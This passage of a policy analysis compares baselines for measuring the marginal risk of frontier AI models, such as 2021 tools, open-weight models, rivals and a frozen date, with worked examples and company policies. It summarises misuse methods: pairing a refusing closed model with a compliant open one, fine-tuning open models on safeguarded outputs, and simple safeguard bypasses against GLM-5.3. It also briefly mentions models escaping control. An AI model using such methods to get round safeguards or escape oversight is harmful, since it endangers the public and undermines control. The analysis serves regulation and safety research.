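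OpenAI says Meta's earlier framework partly inspired its own very similar criterion. But OpenAI's baseline excludes only "frontier AI", and it gives 2021 as an example date rather than a fixed one. OpenAI's baseline could therefore include an older, weaker chatbot that Meta's would exclude.

Meta also uses a baseline without frontier AI in its cyberattack scenarios, where it compares cost and time. One scenario involves finding and exploiting software flaws for much less money or time than would be feasible without frontier AI. The flaws are ones that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. Measuring only the success rate would miss this kind of uplift, because a model that finds a flaw in an hour doesn't raise the success rate of experts who would always find it eventually.

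### The best open-weight model

A determined attacker can keep a copy of an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so that model is a realistic baseline for what the attacker could still do if a regulator blocked the new one. In the example, blocking the new model would lower the attacker's chance of success from 17% to 14%, not to 5%.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says the company considers a model's uplift relative to other tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models". This comparison is one part of a "holistic risk assessment" that also covers safeguards and conditions in society. Microsoft does not specify how much weight the comparison carries, so a model that barely improves on an open one could still receive a high risk rating. This flexibility may be sensible inside a company, but if a statute copied it, developers would have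 little idea whether their models were legal.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has encouraged a similarly broad comparison. The second draft of its voluntary guidance on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1, released in January 2025, advises developers to consider the risk a model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a developer included every existing model, the comparison would fall in the lower half of the table, where neither law flags the new model.

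The comparison also depends on whether researchers test each model with its safeguards on. Microsoft and Meta both assign their initial risk ratings before they take safeguards into account. This allows a fair comparison with an open-weight model whose users have removed its safeguards. In the example, novices succeed 17% of the time with the new model and 14% with the open-weight one. But most customers would use the new model with its safeguards on. If these cut novices' success rate to 8%, the new model would be less useful to an attacker than the free open-weight one, although a thief who stole the new model's weights would still have the 17% version. A law that uses this baseline should therefore say whether it means the new model with or without its safeguards.

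Williams and colleagues read the European Code of Practice as allowing a developer to compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect it from theft. They find it less clear whether the Code allows the same comparison for measures against misuse. The distinction makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than a free one.

Smaller differences also require larger trials to detect. A trial would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 5% and 17% at the usual significance level, and about 2,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the gap between 14% and 17%.

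### A competitor's model

Meta used to rely heavily on a baseline that includes competitors' models. According to Williams and colleagues, its 2025 framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and a model was critical only if the attack would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, these tests exclude any model with an equally capable rival, so if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would meet the thresholds.

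The current version keeps "uniquely enable" in only one part of its "Critical" tier, for a model whose release would create a risk that Meta cannot mitigate. The "High" tier covers any model that could "substantially contribute" to an attack, and Meta will not release such a model without sufficient safeguards. The new model in the example would not uniquely enable an attack, because a rival's model is nearly as useful. But it could substantially contribute to one, because it more than triples the success rate achieved with 2021 tools. Meta still tests comparable outside models and publishes the results for context.

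A competitor's model is a weaker baseline than an open one because its owner can withdraw it, improve its safeguards or ban suspicious users. If the competitor shut its model down, the best remaining alternative would be the open model at 14%. The baseline would change only slightly in this example, but it would change a lot in a market without good open models.

It is also hard to measure. The developer may have to test a rival's product with its safeguards in place, or rely on published results from different tests. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to judge even their own models: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still working out whether the model needed them. An error of a few points would exceed the two-point gap in the example.

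The developer also has a reason to overestimate rivals' models, because a higher baseline makes its own model's uplift look smaller. If its model gives a success rate of 17% and a rival's gives 6%, the uplift is 11 points, but if the developer estimates the rival's rate at 15%, the uplift appears to be only two points. In October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks referred to competitors' models in some form, and some would let the company relax its own safeguards if a rival had weaker ones.

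### The developer's own last model

A developer knows its own previous model better than any other. It can run the same tests on the old and new models, with the same settings and without safeguards, so it does not have to guess what a rival has built. Outside testers often make this comparison too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" in the biological capabilities of OpenAI's latest flagship.

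The model could still be dangerous. SecureBio also found that it "remained highly capable", and a model that only slightly improves on a dangerous one is dangerous too. Small improvements can also add up without any single release crossing a threshold. Suppose the company in the example released its last model when the only alternative was the tools of 2021. That model raised the success rate from 5% to 9%, a gain of four points and a ratio of 1.8. The new one raises it from 9% to 17%, a gain of eight points and a ratio of 1.9. Neither release crosses either threshold, but together they raise the rate by 12 points and more than triple it.

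A company could make the steps even smaller by releasing more often, or by choosing a recent minor update as its "last model". A new company has no last model, so the law would need another baseline for its first release.

Comparison with an earlier model is more useful for deciding when to test again. Under Meta's framework, a slightly modified model keeps the risk rating of the original model, while a change that materially increases relevant capabilities calls for a new report. The comparison can also reveal weakened safeguards. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external filters switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier models in the same condition. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a test of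 the finished product would have missed the weakness.

### Help from a human expert

If the baseline were an expert's help, almost no model would count as dangerous. In the example, 30% of novices succeed with an expert as tutor, so the new model's uplift over that baseline is negative. But few virologists would agree to teach a stranger to make a weapon, and many would call the police, so the novice's realistic alternative to the model is to have no tutor.

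Companies tend to use expert ability as a benchmark for the model. One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's second biological tier is that it gives help "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts". Meta moves on to harder and more realistic tests when its models match or beat human experts at professional hacking challenges. The weapons clause of SB 53 also uses expert ability as a benchmark.

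This approach needs a threshold of its own. Compared with the tools of 2021, the tutor adds 25 percentage points and the new model adds 12, so the model gives about half as much help as the tutor. A law that required help equal to an expert's would not cover the model, even though the model more than triples the success rate.

Comparing a model with an expert tutor on quality alone can also understate the danger, because a tutor can teach only a few people at a time. A model half as good but available to a million people could do far more damage.

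### A limit on risk itself

A law could limit the harm people should expect once a model is released, rather than what the model adds to some set of tools. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made a related proposal when it reviewed Anthropic's original safety policy. Its *Responsible Scaling* recommends thresholds based on "absolute risk above a given baseline, rather than relative risk over said baseline".

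This proposal still uses a baseline, despite the word "absolute". It measures marginal risk as the number of additional disasters per year rather than as a multiple, so doubling a tiny risk counts for less than doubling a large one.

IAPS based its suggested limits on the risks that other industries tolerate. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, it found the maximum tolerable rate ranged from one per 10,000 years to one per ten billion years. Rates that people would consider "broadly acceptable" were generally about a hundred times lower. IAPS thought Anthropic's thresholds at the time probably allowed more risk than this. It wanted a government or industry body to eventually set standard figures so that companies would not choose their own.

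The sample threshold that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose also states marginal risk in absolute terms. They mean the likelihood that criminals actually cause serious damage, not that a novice passes a laboratory test, so uplift is only one part of the calculation.

In its simplest form, it is:

disasters per year = serious attempts per year × success rate × share of successes that kill at least 1,000 people

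Suppose there is one serious attempt per century, one in ten successful attempts kills that many people, and every attacker uses the best help available under each baseline. The most lenient limit that IAPS found is one disaster in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 per year.

| Quantity the law limits | Disasters per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk with the tools of 2021 | 0.00005 | Yes |
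| Total risk with the new model | 0.00017 | No |
| Risk the new model adds to the tools of 2021 | 0.00012 | No |
| Risk the new model adds to the best open-weight model | 0.00003 | Yes |

Stating the risk in absolute terms still leaves a choice of baseline, because the new model exceeds the limit when compared with the tools of 2021 but not when compared with the open model. Without a baseline, the limit would apply to total risk. In 2021, that risk was already 500,000 times the strictest limit in the range, which is one disaster in ten billion years. A law that applied this limit to total risk would therefore forbid every new model, including one that gave attackers no help.

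The results also depend on guesses, such as how often serious attempts occur. If they occur once a decade instead of once a century, every figure in the table rises tenfold, and even the risk added to the open model exceeds the lenient limit. Serious attempts are too rare for anyone to say with confidence which guess is better.

Researchers can estimate the uplift ratio without knowing how many terrorists there are, because the unknown quantities cancel out. If the number of attempts and the share of successes that are deadly stay the same, the new model multiplies the risk by 17 ÷ 5, or 3.4, whether attempts come once a decade or once a century. The unknowns don't cancel if the model leads more people to try or makes each success deadlier.

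Koessler and her co-authors recommend a compromise in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. OpenAI's newer framework has some of this structure. The company estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, but its published tiers describe what a model can do, and it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment".

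A capability test needs no baseline. A law could flag any model with which more than 10% of novices complete the laboratory task. It would catch the new model at 17%, the competitor's at 15% and the open model at 14%, but not the search engine at 6%. The developer would not need a control group or any knowledge of its rivals. But if ordinary search passed 10%, the law could flag a model that gave novices no more help than a search engine, and legislators would have to raise the limit.

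OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is a test of this kind. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, whatever other hacking tools exist. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level. Citing this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The test did not require OpenAI to first work out what hackers could do without Astra.

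## Whether a danger already available elsewhere still counts

Unlike OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, a law with a post-AI baseline counts a model as less dangerous if people can already get similar help from another one. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A comparable model is already available.
2. Anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from that model.
3. One more model therefore adds little harm.
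4. The law should therefore not treat the new model as dangerous.

OpenAI used part of this argument in August 2025 to justify releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) concluded that the release added only a small marginal risk, based partly on a comparison with open-weight models already available for download. The paper also cited the model's limited absolute capability, and warned that a series of such releases could eventually reach dangerous levels.

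Whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere is a factual question, and the answer may differ between models. If they can, deciding whether the law should ignore the new model is partly a moral judgement.

### A comparable model that stays available

A developer who relies on this argument has to know both what the other model can do and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues point out that companies keep some safeguards secret, and that a tester who only observes a model's behaviour may miss others. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. A developer could therefore underestimate a rival's safeguards and weaken its own without good reason.

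Open-weight models are easier to examine, but the comparison is still noisy. The gpt-oss researchers found that how their model compared with others depended on the test. They also compared models only on test scores, but an attacker might care just as much about how often a model invents facts or how easy it is to retrain.

The comparison also holds only while the other model remains available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw it. Suppose a regulator exempts a new model in March because a rival's closed chatbot gives the same dangerous help, and the rival fixes its chatbot in June. The exempted model is now the only source of that help. The regulator could end the exemption, but if the new model is open-weight, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

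### Whether attackers would switch

In a brief published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and colleagues consider a company that lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival. They say the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

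An attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous and may use the most famous one instead. Switching models is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open one can require powerful computers and some technical skill. These are reasons to doubt that every attacker would switch, but they are not based on measurements of what attackers do. A well-organised terrorist group would probably find the open model, while someone acting on impulse might only use the chatbot already on their phone.

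In the hypothetical laboratory task from the comparison of baselines, novices succeed 17% of the time with the new model, 14% with the best open-weight model and 6% with today's search engines without AI. In this example, every attacker would use the new model if it were on sale. If a regulator blocked it, some would switch to the open-weight model and the rest would use search.

| Share who would switch to the open model | Average success if the new model is blocked | What the new model adds | Uplift ratio |
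|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 3 points | 1.2 |
| 50% | 10% | 7 points | 1.7 |
| 25% | 8% | 9 points | 2.1 |
| 0% | 6% | 11 points | 2.8 |

Comparing the two models directly gives an uplift of three points, but that figure is right only if every attacker would use the other model if the new one were unavailable. If only a quarter would, the new model more than doubles the average success rate, and the law with a twofold threshold would cover it. A post-AI baseline therefore needs evidence about attackers' behaviour as well as about the models.

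A company that publicly argues that its model's dangerous capabilities are already available elsewhere may make that argument more accurate. When it names a rival's model as equally dangerous, it tells attackers where else to look.

### Using two models together

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether people could misuse two models together when neither was much use alone. They paired strong closed models, which usually refused harmful requests, with weaker open-weight models, which usually complied but often lacked the skill. They gave the strong model the difficult but innocent part of each task and the weak model the easy but harmful part.

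In one experiment, models had to write working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. The pair that gained the most, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Having each model do both parts of the task itself helped little, so the gain came mostly from combining the models rather than from splitting up the work.

Other pairs of models gained less. One open model succeeded about 25% of the time alone and only 31% with Claude 3 Opus. An AI model also wrote the programming problems used in the tests, and another graded the answers. All these models are now obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method needs only one model with the skill and another that will not refuse.

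The closed model's safeguards stayed on throughout, and it never had to produce anything harmful. This reverses the prior-availability argument, because the open model made the closed one more dangerous rather than redundant.

Later work found that the effect can outlast access to the closed model. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), researchers trained open models on harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded frontier model, which made the open models better at harmful tasks. The gain grew with the frontier model's ability and the amount of training data. A regulator who compared the two models after the training might find little difference between them and conclude that the frontier model added no danger, even though its answers had produced the improvement.

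An uplift trial can account for people combining the models by giving one group the open model and the other group both. Suppose 25% of novices in the laboratory example succeed with both. The new model then adds 11 points to the open model's 14%, rather than three, and the law with a ten-point threshold would cover it. To also account for the training effect, the trial would have to use a copy of the open model saved before the new model's release.

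### Harms that grow with use

The argument that a danger already available elsewhere shouldn't count is weakest for harms that don't depend on anyone seeking dangerous help, such as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice or worsens a user's delusions. Williams and colleagues expect such harms to grow with the number of people exposed. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a second one just as bad that attracts ten million people who didn't use the first will harm about 100 more. The total stays the same only if the second chatbot takes all its users from the first.

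The number of deployed systems matters too. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models have almost a 2% chance that at least one escapes, provided the risks are independent. The combined chance would be lower if both models tended to fail for the same reasons, because their failures would often coincide. It could be higher if escaped models helped each other, for example by exchanging code.

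### What companies say about rivals' safeguards

Some companies have reserved the right to lower their own safeguards if a rival does not match them. OpenAI added such a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then adjust its requirements only if it does all of the following:

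- concludes that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). Williams and colleagues warn that clauses of this kind can let the least responsible company set the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival does little to prevent this. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could keep its promise while stopping only 25%. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent such a cut, and OpenAI could not judge whether it met that condition without knowing whether attackers would switch models or combine them.

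The framework also contains a less conspicuous version of the argument. When OpenAI's internal safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models. This passage does not repeat the conditions about public acknowledgement and staying ahead of the rival.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has no clause about rivals' safeguards, but it leaves the *Preparedness Framework* in force. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was still using that framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

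Anthropic's position has changed more. Its first policy, from 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would otherwise pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but by then it had a broader exception. If a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because the added risk would be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. This exception went further than the prior-availability argument supports, because it also covered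 rival models that did not exist yet and that attackers therefore could not use.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the version that took effect in July, the company no longer promises to keep the absolute risk of its own models acceptable regardless of what other companies do. The policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take alone from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following by itself. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

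Under the new policy, when industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, by comparing itself with rivals, it must publish the comparison and explain how it affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

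Comparisons with rivals can also make Anthropic more cautious. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly advanced model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay its own work until it at least matches their protections. It also promises a similar delay if it is clearly in the lead.

Other companies' clauses are less detailed. Williams and colleagues report that Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft for making its risk assessment "contingent on other companies' risk tolerance", because Microsoft counts open-weight models among the available alternatives.

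OpenAI and Anthropic largely separate deciding whether a model is dangerous from deciding what to do about it. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools of 2021. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release does not change either baseline, but it can change the safeguards each company requires. A statute could likewise define danger without regard to what is available elsewhere, and let a regulator consider that when choosing a remedy. The developer would still have to test the model and report the danger, even if the regulator decided that blocking the model would achieve nothing.

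### The careless laboratory

Some critics think it is wrong to excuse a dangerous model because others exist, whether or not its users would switch to them. They compare an AI developer to a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its managers learned that another laboratory was just as careless, few people would think this made their own conduct acceptable.

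The analogy works better for accidents than for misuse. Either laboratory could start a pandemic by itself, so the second adds nearly as much risk as the first. The chance of a pandemic within a year is about 11% with one laboratory and about 21% with two. That increase is large, so the managers would have no excuse even under a rule that considered only marginal risk.

Two shops that sell poison to anyone who asks would be a closer parallel to misuse. Closing one might save nobody if its customers could buy from the other. Many people would still blame a shopkeeper who knowingly sold poison to a murderer, but it is less obvious that the law should close one shop and leave the other open.

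Defenders of marginal risk have replied with a case in which an extra developer adds little risk. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points because catastrophe is already so likely with two.

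The arithmetic is correct, but it is a poor basis for a law. Each of the three developers could treat the other two as the baseline and claim to add less than three percentage points of risk. A law that tolerated that much added risk would allow all three to continue, with an 89.3% chance of catastrophe.

Another reply is that developers seldom justify their work this way, because they believe taking part improves the chance of a good outcome. The critics answer that they object to marginal risk as an accepted standard, whatever a developer's motives. They add that the standard discourages cooperation, because it treats other developers' behaviour as fixed when they could all agree to stop.

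Biosecurity experts sometimes reason about marginal risk. If several laboratories already work with a virus, they may consider the risk from one more relatively low, while a new pathogen would bring new risks. But Williams and colleagues note that those laboratories work under strict regulation, and they doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

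### When a restriction would change nothing

The best defence of the argument is that a restriction that prevents no harm has drawbacks and no benefits. Suppose a dangerous open-weight model is already on thousands of computers, every attacker knows how to use it, and a new closed model would give them no further help, alone or in combination. Blocking the new model would prevent no attacks. It would deprive doctors, scientists and ordinary customers of a useful product, and might push some of them towards the open model, which nobody can centrally monitor. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that fixed historical baselines could hold developers back while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

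A restriction that prevents only a little harm can also block benefits that outweigh that harm. In the earlier risk calculation, where every attacker uses the best help available, the new model adds 0.00003 disasters per year to the risk from the open model, or about one every 33,000 years. If each disaster killed 1,000 people, blocking the model would save one life every 33 years on average, and a model that sped up medical research might easily save more. If each disaster killed a million people, blocking the model would save 30 lives a year on average, and the case for restricting it would be much stronger.

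This defence suits a company better than a legislature. A company controls only its own models, but a legislature can also restrict those of the company's rivals. A law that covered two equally dangerous closed models could remove the danger instead of excusing each model because the other exists. Anthropic says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers.

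The defence is therefore most convincing when the law cannot control the alternative, such as an open-weight model that people have already downloaded or a service based in a country that will not cooperate. Even then, a regulator could require safeguards on the new model instead of blocking it. Safeguards usually burden the public much less than a ban, so they can be worthwhile even if some attackers would switch to the open model.

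## How the baseline moves as public AI tools improve

If a law counts public AI models in its baseline, an open-weight model that people have already downloaded can keep the next release from counting as dangerous. Once that release is public, it becomes part of the baseline too, so each release makes the law more lenient towards later ones.

Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a laboratory task with ordinary tools. Each new model raises the success rate by six percentage points, and the law covers any model that raises it at least ten points above the rate with the last public model.

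| Release | Success with the new model | Lead over the last public model | Lead over a baseline frozen at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 2 | 17% | 6 points | 12 points |
| 3 | 23% | 6 points | 18 points |
| 5 | 35% | 6 points | 30 points |
| 10 | 65% | 6 points | 60 points |

After ten releases, novices succeed 65% of the time, yet no release has met the law's ten-point threshold. If the baseline had been frozen at 5%, the second release would have met it. With a moving baseline, no model can meet the threshold once public tools give novices a success rate above 90%, because fewer than ten points remain to be gained.

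The first release would trigger a twofold threshold, because 11% is more than double 5%, but none of the other nine would, because the same six-point increase is a smaller proportion of a higher baseline. If each release stayed just under the limit by multiplying the success rate by 1.9, the rate would rise from 5% to 65% in four releases.

The baseline can also jump, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that an irresponsible developer can shift it for everyone by releasing a risky model. Suppose that after the first release in the table, a company not subject to the law publishes an open-weight model with which 35% of novices succeed. A domestic company could then release a model with which 44% succeed without triggering the law, although a day earlier any model at 21% or more would have triggered it.

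If companies may include systems they expect rivals to release in the baseline, it can rise before those systems are released. Koessler and colleagues fear that each company would then behave recklessly, partly because it expected its competitors to do the same.

### Speed multiplied by lag

A little algebra shows what a moving baseline measures. Suppose the best closed model raises novices' success rate by *v* points per month, starting from 5%, and the best open-weight model is always *L* months behind. After *t* months:

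- success with the best closed model = 5 + *vt*
- success with the best open-weight model = 5 + *v*(*t* − *L*)
- uplift over the open-weight model = *vL*

The time *t* cancels out, so the uplift is the same whether novices succeed in 10% of attempts or 80%. It depends only on how fast frontier models improve and how far public tools lag behind them. The law therefore measures how far the leading company is ahead of public tools, which is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is.

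If progress is six points every three months, *v* is two points per month. The ten-point law then covers the leading model only if open-weight developers take at least five months to catch up. If they catch up sooner, the law never applies, even though dangerous help is reaching the public faster. If the baseline also includes rivals' closed models, a company in second place has no head start and can never trigger the law.

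### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The best open-weight model on 3 December, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grew because nobody had released a better open model since.

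Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Two earlier flagship open models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, had lags of between 71 and 130 days. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so these figures describe only the publicly visible lead.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, and it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

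The next table applies the invented rate of two points per month to these real lags. The lags come from tests of the models themselves rather than from uplift trials, so the results only illustrate how sensitive the law would be.

| Baseline | Lag | Uplift of the leading closed model | Does the ten-point law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 4 November | 64 days | About 4 points | No |
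| Best open-weight model, 3 December | 93 days | About 6 points | No |
| Best American open-weight model, 3 December | 177 days | About 12 points | Yes |
| Best open-weight model for hacking, October | 6–7 months | 12–14 points | Yes |

A law would cover the leading closed model only if its baseline excluded Chinese models, even though the closed model is equally dangerous either way.

Progress is less steady than the algebra assumes. Raschka's scores imply that the closed frontier rose by roughly 14 points between early June and early September, and by about 31 points in the next three months. A three-month lag therefore meant a much larger difference in ability in December than in the summer, and a statute that defined the gap in months would not reflect the change.

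How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. One possible reason is that developers can train their models for tests they have seen. A company that wanted its model's uplift to look small could compare the model with open ones on public tests.

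Whether the lag is longer in hacking or in overall ability can also change. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier American models. It found that GLM-5.2 resembled a model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, so its lag was shorter in hacking than overall.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found it four months behind the frontier on short hacking exercises and almost seven on long simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025. It treats the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before the same abilities become available without safeguards. At two points of uplift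 per month of lag, the shorter lag would reduce the measured uplift from 12–20 points to 8–14, making the law less likely to apply even though defenders would have less time to prepare.

### Five months in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders, because the model could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. A model with restricted access adds little to a baseline of public tools, so a company that wanted to release a similar model to the public that month would have had no comparable public tool to cite.

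By the end of September it could have cited GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that this open-weight model is also strong at building complete attacks. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

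According to *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A post-AI baseline would include this capability, so the same capability in the next closed model would not count as marginal uplift.

The delay still did some good. Mythos Preview's selected users found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 was released, according to Fasano and colleagues. This improved defences, so the same hacking ability may have been less dangerous in September than in April. A law could take such improvements into account without treating another model's release as an excuse.

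Over a longer period, the gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models has stayed roughly constant while both have improved. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven points behind on its general index, which it compared to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, it put the difference at eight points and compared it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Uplift measured against a moving baseline would have been almost the same on both dates, even though GPT-5 was the stronger model in the first comparison and the weaker one in the second.

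### Warnings about the total

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Jide Alaga and Michael Chen define a post-AI baseline as one that includes the models already available that add most to risk, so each new model is compared with the most dangerous public one. They argue that as developers shift towards such baselines, each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to say which baseline they use, to be more open about what drives their risk estimates, and to prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes too high. The last request is the hardest for one company to meet, because other companies' models create most of the combined risk.

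Open-weight releases raise the baseline permanently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that comparison with other language models can be useful, but opposes relying on it alone. The Berkeley researchers say that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to "an exponential growth in risk". Under a law with a ratio threshold, the growth can be exponential because each release may multiply the risk by almost the permitted ratio. Under a threshold in percentage points, the growth is steady but can continue until the success rate approaches 100%.

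They recommend setting thresholds well below the intolerable level, perhaps halfway to a human expert's ability for models planned for open release. They also suggest treating a small gain as a reason to look for other dangerous abilities rather than as proof of safety. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, agree that tests should trigger precautions earlier for open models. Both recommendations would delay the problem, but a lower threshold doesn't stop the drift if the baseline keeps moving. In the first table, a threshold of seven points would fail as completely as one of ten.

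OpenAI's 2025 study of its open-weight model gpt-oss used both a moving comparison and a more stable one. The researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they gave it a web browser and tasks related to creating biological threats, and for cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests. They compared the results with both open and closed models.

gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Even after the hostile training, it performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High level in both fields. Every new open-weight release, including gpt-oss itself, would make the comparison with open models easier to pass, but not the comparison with the High level for biology, because that level refers to the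 tools of 2021.

Developers of open and closed models can also use each other's releases to justify their own. Suppose a company releases a closed model because it is only nine points better than the best open one. An open-weight developer then releases a model that matches it, because anyone can already pay for the same help. The next closed model can be nine points better again. Each comparison may be accurate, and each developer can sincerely say that it followed the other.

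### Search engines, web pages and people

A baseline that excludes AI models can still gradually come to include AI. Search engines that put AI answers above their links may get better at coaching without anyone announcing a new model. Suppose 6% of novices succeed with an old-fashioned search engine, 12% with one that includes AI answers, and 17% with a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 11 points over the old search engine but only five over the new one. If the law's baseline is "internet search", the chatbot could fall below the ten-point threshold after an ordinary update to the search engine.

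AI text on websites is harder to detect. People may forget that a model wrote a particular forum post, and a researcher who blocks a control group's access to chatbots cannot reliably identify every web page that contains AI text.

Public AI tools also raise the baseline by teaching people. A student who has spent three years asking a chatbot about chemistry still has that knowledge in a control group without access to one. So does a knowledgeable friend whom a novice might ask for help, if that friend learned the same way. The control group then does better partly because of earlier AI, so the new model's uplift looks smaller. The effect is weak at first but will grow as fewer people remain who learned a subject without such tools.

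None of these changes requires a decision by a developer or regulator. They also affect a moving pre-AI baseline, such as the one in SB 53, even though rivals' releases otherwise have little effect on it.

### A fixed date

The simplest answer to drift is a frozen baseline, which in the opening example catches the second release and every later one.

The main objection to a frozen baseline is that eventually nobody can test against it. A court in 2035 could not recreate the internet of 2021 for a group of volunteers. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is already difficult to recreate, and it gets harder each year as websites close or change, companies retire old models, and researchers find fewer recruits who have never learned anything from AI.

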